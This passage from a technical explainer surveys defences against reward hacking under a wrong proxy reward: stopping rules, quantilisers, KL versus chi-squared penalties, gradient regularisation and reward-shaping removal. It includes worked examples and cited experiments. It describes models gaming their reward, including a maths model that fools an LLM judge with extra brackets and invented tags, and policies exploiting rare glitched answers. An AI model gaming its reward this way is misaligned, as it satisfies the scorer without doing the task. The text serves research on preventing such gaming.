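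The angle between the two rewards, here about 37 degrees, measures how wrong the proxy is. A smaller angle makes a turn at the boundary less likely to lower the true reward. Each new boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as training continues.

### When to stop

A designer who does not know the true reward may still be able to say that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. A change in the policy is then safe for every such reward only if the angle between the change and the proxy, plus θ, is at most 90 degrees. This gives the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which is to stop as soon as

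proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

The robot's reward vector has length √5, or 2.24, so with θ at 37 degrees the threshold is 1.34. The first stage gains 2.24 per unit of distance, but the second gains only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the robot stops after the first stage with a true reward of 4. Stopping there is also the maximin policy, because any other division of the robot's time would earn less than 4 under some reward of the same length within 37 degrees of the proxy.

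The rule can also stop training too soon. If tidying were worth 1 an hour and delivering were worth nothing, the true reward would be 27 degrees from the proxy. The robot would stop with a true reward of 2, although more training would have raised it to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell during optimisation in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In experiments where the true reward never fell, stopping early could not have raised it. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. Its guarantee also requires that the designer not underestimate θ, though overestimating it only makes the agent stop earlier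 than necessary.

### Quantilisers

Another approach needs a policy that the designer already trusts, such as a record of what people have done, but no estimate of how wrong the proxy is. *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The announcement gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

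Taylor's agent, a quantiliser, ranks the trusted policy's actions by proxy reward and keeps the top fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy takes them. Let D(a) be the chance that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantiliser does. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. All the others have a probability of 0. For every action, therefore,

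Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden harm of an action, which the proxy leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying by it and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000, while a maximiser might cause one every time. In CVaR, the same kind of cap limits how far nature can raise the chance of a bad outcome.

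The protection need not require giving up much proxy reward. If the trusted policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, it averages 50, the quantiliser averages 95 and the maximiser averages 100.

One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, considers Taylor's optimality theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. Roughly, the theorem is that no agent does better than a quantiliser if the designer knows only that the trusted policy's expected harm is limited. In the worst case, all the hidden harm is in the one action whose probability the agent has raised most, so the harm depends only on that increase. Among agents that keep the increase within a factor of 1/q, the one with the most proxy reward raises the probability of its best actions to the limit and drops the rest, as a quantiliser does.

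Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. A disaster can happen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in one sample. With ten samples, a one-in-10,000 disaster has a chance of at most one in 1,000. With 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues used, the bound for the same disaster is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### What the quantiliser's guarantee leaves out

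The guarantee depends on the trusted policy rarely causing harm. If that policy causes harm in one decision out of ten, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may cause it every time. *When to use quantilization* justifies the assumption that harm is rare by arguing that people may forget to list some failures in a reward function, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves.

The bound also depends on c(a) never being negative. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The policy's average hidden harm is 0, so the bound of ten times that average is also 0. But the quantiliser may choose only harmful actions and cause an average harm of 100.

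Repeated use weakens the protection as well. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the trusted policy in the first example has about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster, and the quantiliser may have a 63% chance. The protection is weaker still when a disaster depends on several decisions together. Suppose a disaster needs three particular choices in a row, and the trusted policy makes each one time in ten, so it causes the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. A quantiliser that decides one step at a time might make all three choices with certainty, because it can make each choice up to ten times as likely. If it ranked whole three-step plans instead, the chance would be at most one in 100, but long plans are much harder to sample and compare.

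There is also a practical obstacle. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls the question of how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

### KL penalties and rare, huge errors

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit, which is to subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy:

average proxy reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it started. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like early stopping. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just made that reward settle sooner. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

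A quantiliser limits how much the probability of each action can increase, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that increase over the actions the policy takes. The KL penalty can therefore be very small even when the probability of an action increases hugely, as long as the action remains rare. Suppose the starting model gives a glitched answer once in a trillion times. The answer is useless, but the reward model gives it a score of 1,000,000 and ordinary answers about 0. A policy that gives the glitched answer once in 1,000 times earns an average proxy reward of about 1,000. Its other answers are no better than before, so the true reward does not improve.

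| Measure of how far this policy has moved | Value |
|---|---|
| KL distance | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared distance | 1,000,000 |
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 1,000,000,000 times |

The KL penalty is negligible next to a gain of 1,000. If the errors can be even larger and their probability falls only as the inverse square of their size, the proxy gain can grow without limit while the KL distance shrinks towards zero.

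Such errors are called heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors become rare much faster as they get larger. If the chance of an error fell exponentially with its size, a one-in-a-trillion error would be only about 28, and the same policy would gain 0.03 instead of 1,000. More generally, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the designer relaxes the penalty if errors are light-tailed.

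Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that looked light-tailed, so the danger may not apply to those models. But they warn that future sources of reward could be different, because heavy tails are common in many real applications. Light tails also don't protect against a proxy whose errors grow in one consistent direction, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism

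A chi-squared penalty would rule out the glitched answer in the example, because it grows with the increase in probability itself and not its logarithm. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use it to guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. They assume that, under the trusted policy, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. After rescaling both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

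proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

The error is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has a standard deviation of 1. A new policy changes how often each state and action occurs. If χ² is the chi-squared distance between the new frequencies and the old ones, the average error can rise by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1 must have a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If more training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the minimum falls to −0.125, so a positive true gain is no longer guaranteed.

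The bound compares how often the policies reach each situation as well as which actions they take there. In the researchers' traffic example, a policy that exploits the proxy stops indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. A modest change in each decision can keep a car on the ramp, producing a state that was almost absent from the trusted data. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives the strength of the penalty as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty is therefore zero for a perfectly correlated proxy, while for a poorly correlated one it keeps the agent close to the trusted policy.

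Maximising a lower bound like this is pessimistic because the agent assumes the worst true reward that fits the evidence. Another pessimistic method trains several reward models and uses the lowest score. Suppose three models rate a glitched answer 9, 9 and 1 and an ordinary one 6, 6 and 5. Using the lowest score favours the ordinary answer, even though the glitched one has a higher average. This would not have helped if all three models had made the same mistake.

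### Avoiding steep rewards

All these penalties keep the agent near a policy that somebody trusts, which also limits what it can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the model move further away but steer it towards places where the proxy is more likely to be right. They maximise

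J(θ) − c × ‖∇J(θ)‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J measures how steeply it changes with the model's parameters θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The method favours flat optima, as sharpness-aware minimisation does. The rationale is that two answers with nearly the same meaning should have nearly the same true reward. If a few extra brackets raise an answer's score from 1 to 5, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the two versions.

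In one experiment, models learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model that could see the correct solutions scored their answers. Without a penalty, the trained model learned to fool this judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In another experiment, a fixed rule checked the final answer and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the models solved. The results for the smaller model are averages over three runs.

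| Training | 0.5B model, language-model judge | 1.5B model, language-model judge | 0.5B model, fixed rule | 1.5B model, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

With the language-model judge, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when it trained without a penalty. The smaller model's judge score rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early and then declined. Accepting a lower judge score raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for the smaller model and 66 for the larger one. With the fixed rule, the gains over no penalty were only 4.1 and 2.8 points, and the model followed the required format slightly less well. With that rule, the KL penalty left the smaller model 7.9 points worse than no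 penalty.

The method also helped when models learned from a reward model instead of a judge. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with a gradient penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so "true reward" here means that model's preferences. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best strength of each penalty, which a designer with no good measure of the true reward could not do as well.

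The penalty added little computation. In another mathematics experiment, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. The theoretical support is weaker, because the theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses words. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may be both flat and wrong, as when a rule rewards every long answer equally, and that their method could then encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

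Image generators provide further evidence that steep rewards are less reliable. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained one with a reward model and measured during training how much a small change to its images could lower their score. As this sensitivity rose, two other models of human preference gave the images lower ratings, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Many things change together during training, so the correlations do not prove that steepness caused the decline.

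### Ignoring harmless changes to the reward

A designer can also apply maximin to a set of possible rewards, as maximum-entropy learning does implicitly. But many of the rewards in such a set lead to the same best behavior. For example, if the warehouse robot earns an extra 5 for entering a corridor and loses 5 for leaving it, its total reward for any complete trip doesn't change, and neither does its best route.

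The general form of such a harmless change adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Over an episode, each state's number enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

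*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa et al., 2026) argues that the adversary wastes effort on these changes. An adversary with perfect information would ignore them, but one that learns from a limited number of episodes makes them by chance. The method trains a network to estimate Φ, subtracts the harmless part from the reward and then updates the policy as usual. The paper proves that exact removal of the harmless part leaves the best worst-case return unchanged. In theory, the method therefore gives up no more reward than ordinary reward-robust training, and any benefit has to come from easier learning.

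They compared the new method with PPO plus either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty on eight tasks, using five seeds and 100 test episodes for each policy. Under the original reward, the new method had the higher average return on every task. With the KL penalty, it raised the return from 2,677 to 3,577 on Walker2d and from 1,583 to 3,288 on HalfCheetah. The average return rose by 17.6% with the entropy bonus and 39.0% with the KL penalty, but two tasks with large scores supplied over two-thirds of the second gain. The comparison methods were already regularised, so these figures do not measure how much reward robustness gives up relative to plain reward maximisation.

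Liu and colleagues added random shifts to the reward during training, which could end up rewarding robots for walking backwards, then scored the robots on the original reward. With large shifts, the Walker2d robot scored −260 under ordinary reward-robust training and −188 under the new method. Restoring a quarter, half and three-quarters of the harmless part lowered the new method's score to −197, −207 and −252, respectively. This is good evidence that removing the harmless part caused the improvement.

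The new method still improved true reward by only about 72 points, and neither robot had learned to walk properly. Without the shifts, the old method scored 2,862 and the new one 3,386. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the wrong reward lowered the new method's score more than the old one's, although the new method scored higher in both conditions.

### Why changed dynamics are a different problem

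A robust MDP varies the transition rule but keeps the reward fixed, so any mistake in the reward remains. Suppose the racing boat scores 120 in calm water and 90 in rough water by circling the lagoon, but only 100 and 70 by racing properly. A reward-maximising agent trained in calm water will circle. A robust agent that prepares for both conditions will also circle, because circling has the higher worst-case score, and robust training would only make it better at circling in rough water.

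Robust training might help by accident. If rough water made the targets in the lagoon hard to reach and cut the score for circling to 40, the maximin agent would race instead. But this works only because the wrong behaviour is fragile. If the agent could find another loop sheltered from the waves, robust training would favour it. Training on more varied levels has the same limitation. It can prevent goal misgeneralisation when the reward is correct, but with a wrong reward it teaches the wrong goal more thoroughly.

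The defences against a wrong reward do not protect against changed dynamics either. The chi-squared bound relies on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured in states the trusted policy has visited. For example, a proxy for good driving may match the true reward closely on dry roads but poorly on ice, so the bound would no longer hold if the roads froze.

Staying close to a trusted policy can even make it harder to cope with something new, because it limits rare successes as well as rare disasters. If an icy road requires a manoeuvre that the trusted driver makes once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes it at most once in 1,000, however much reward it would bring.
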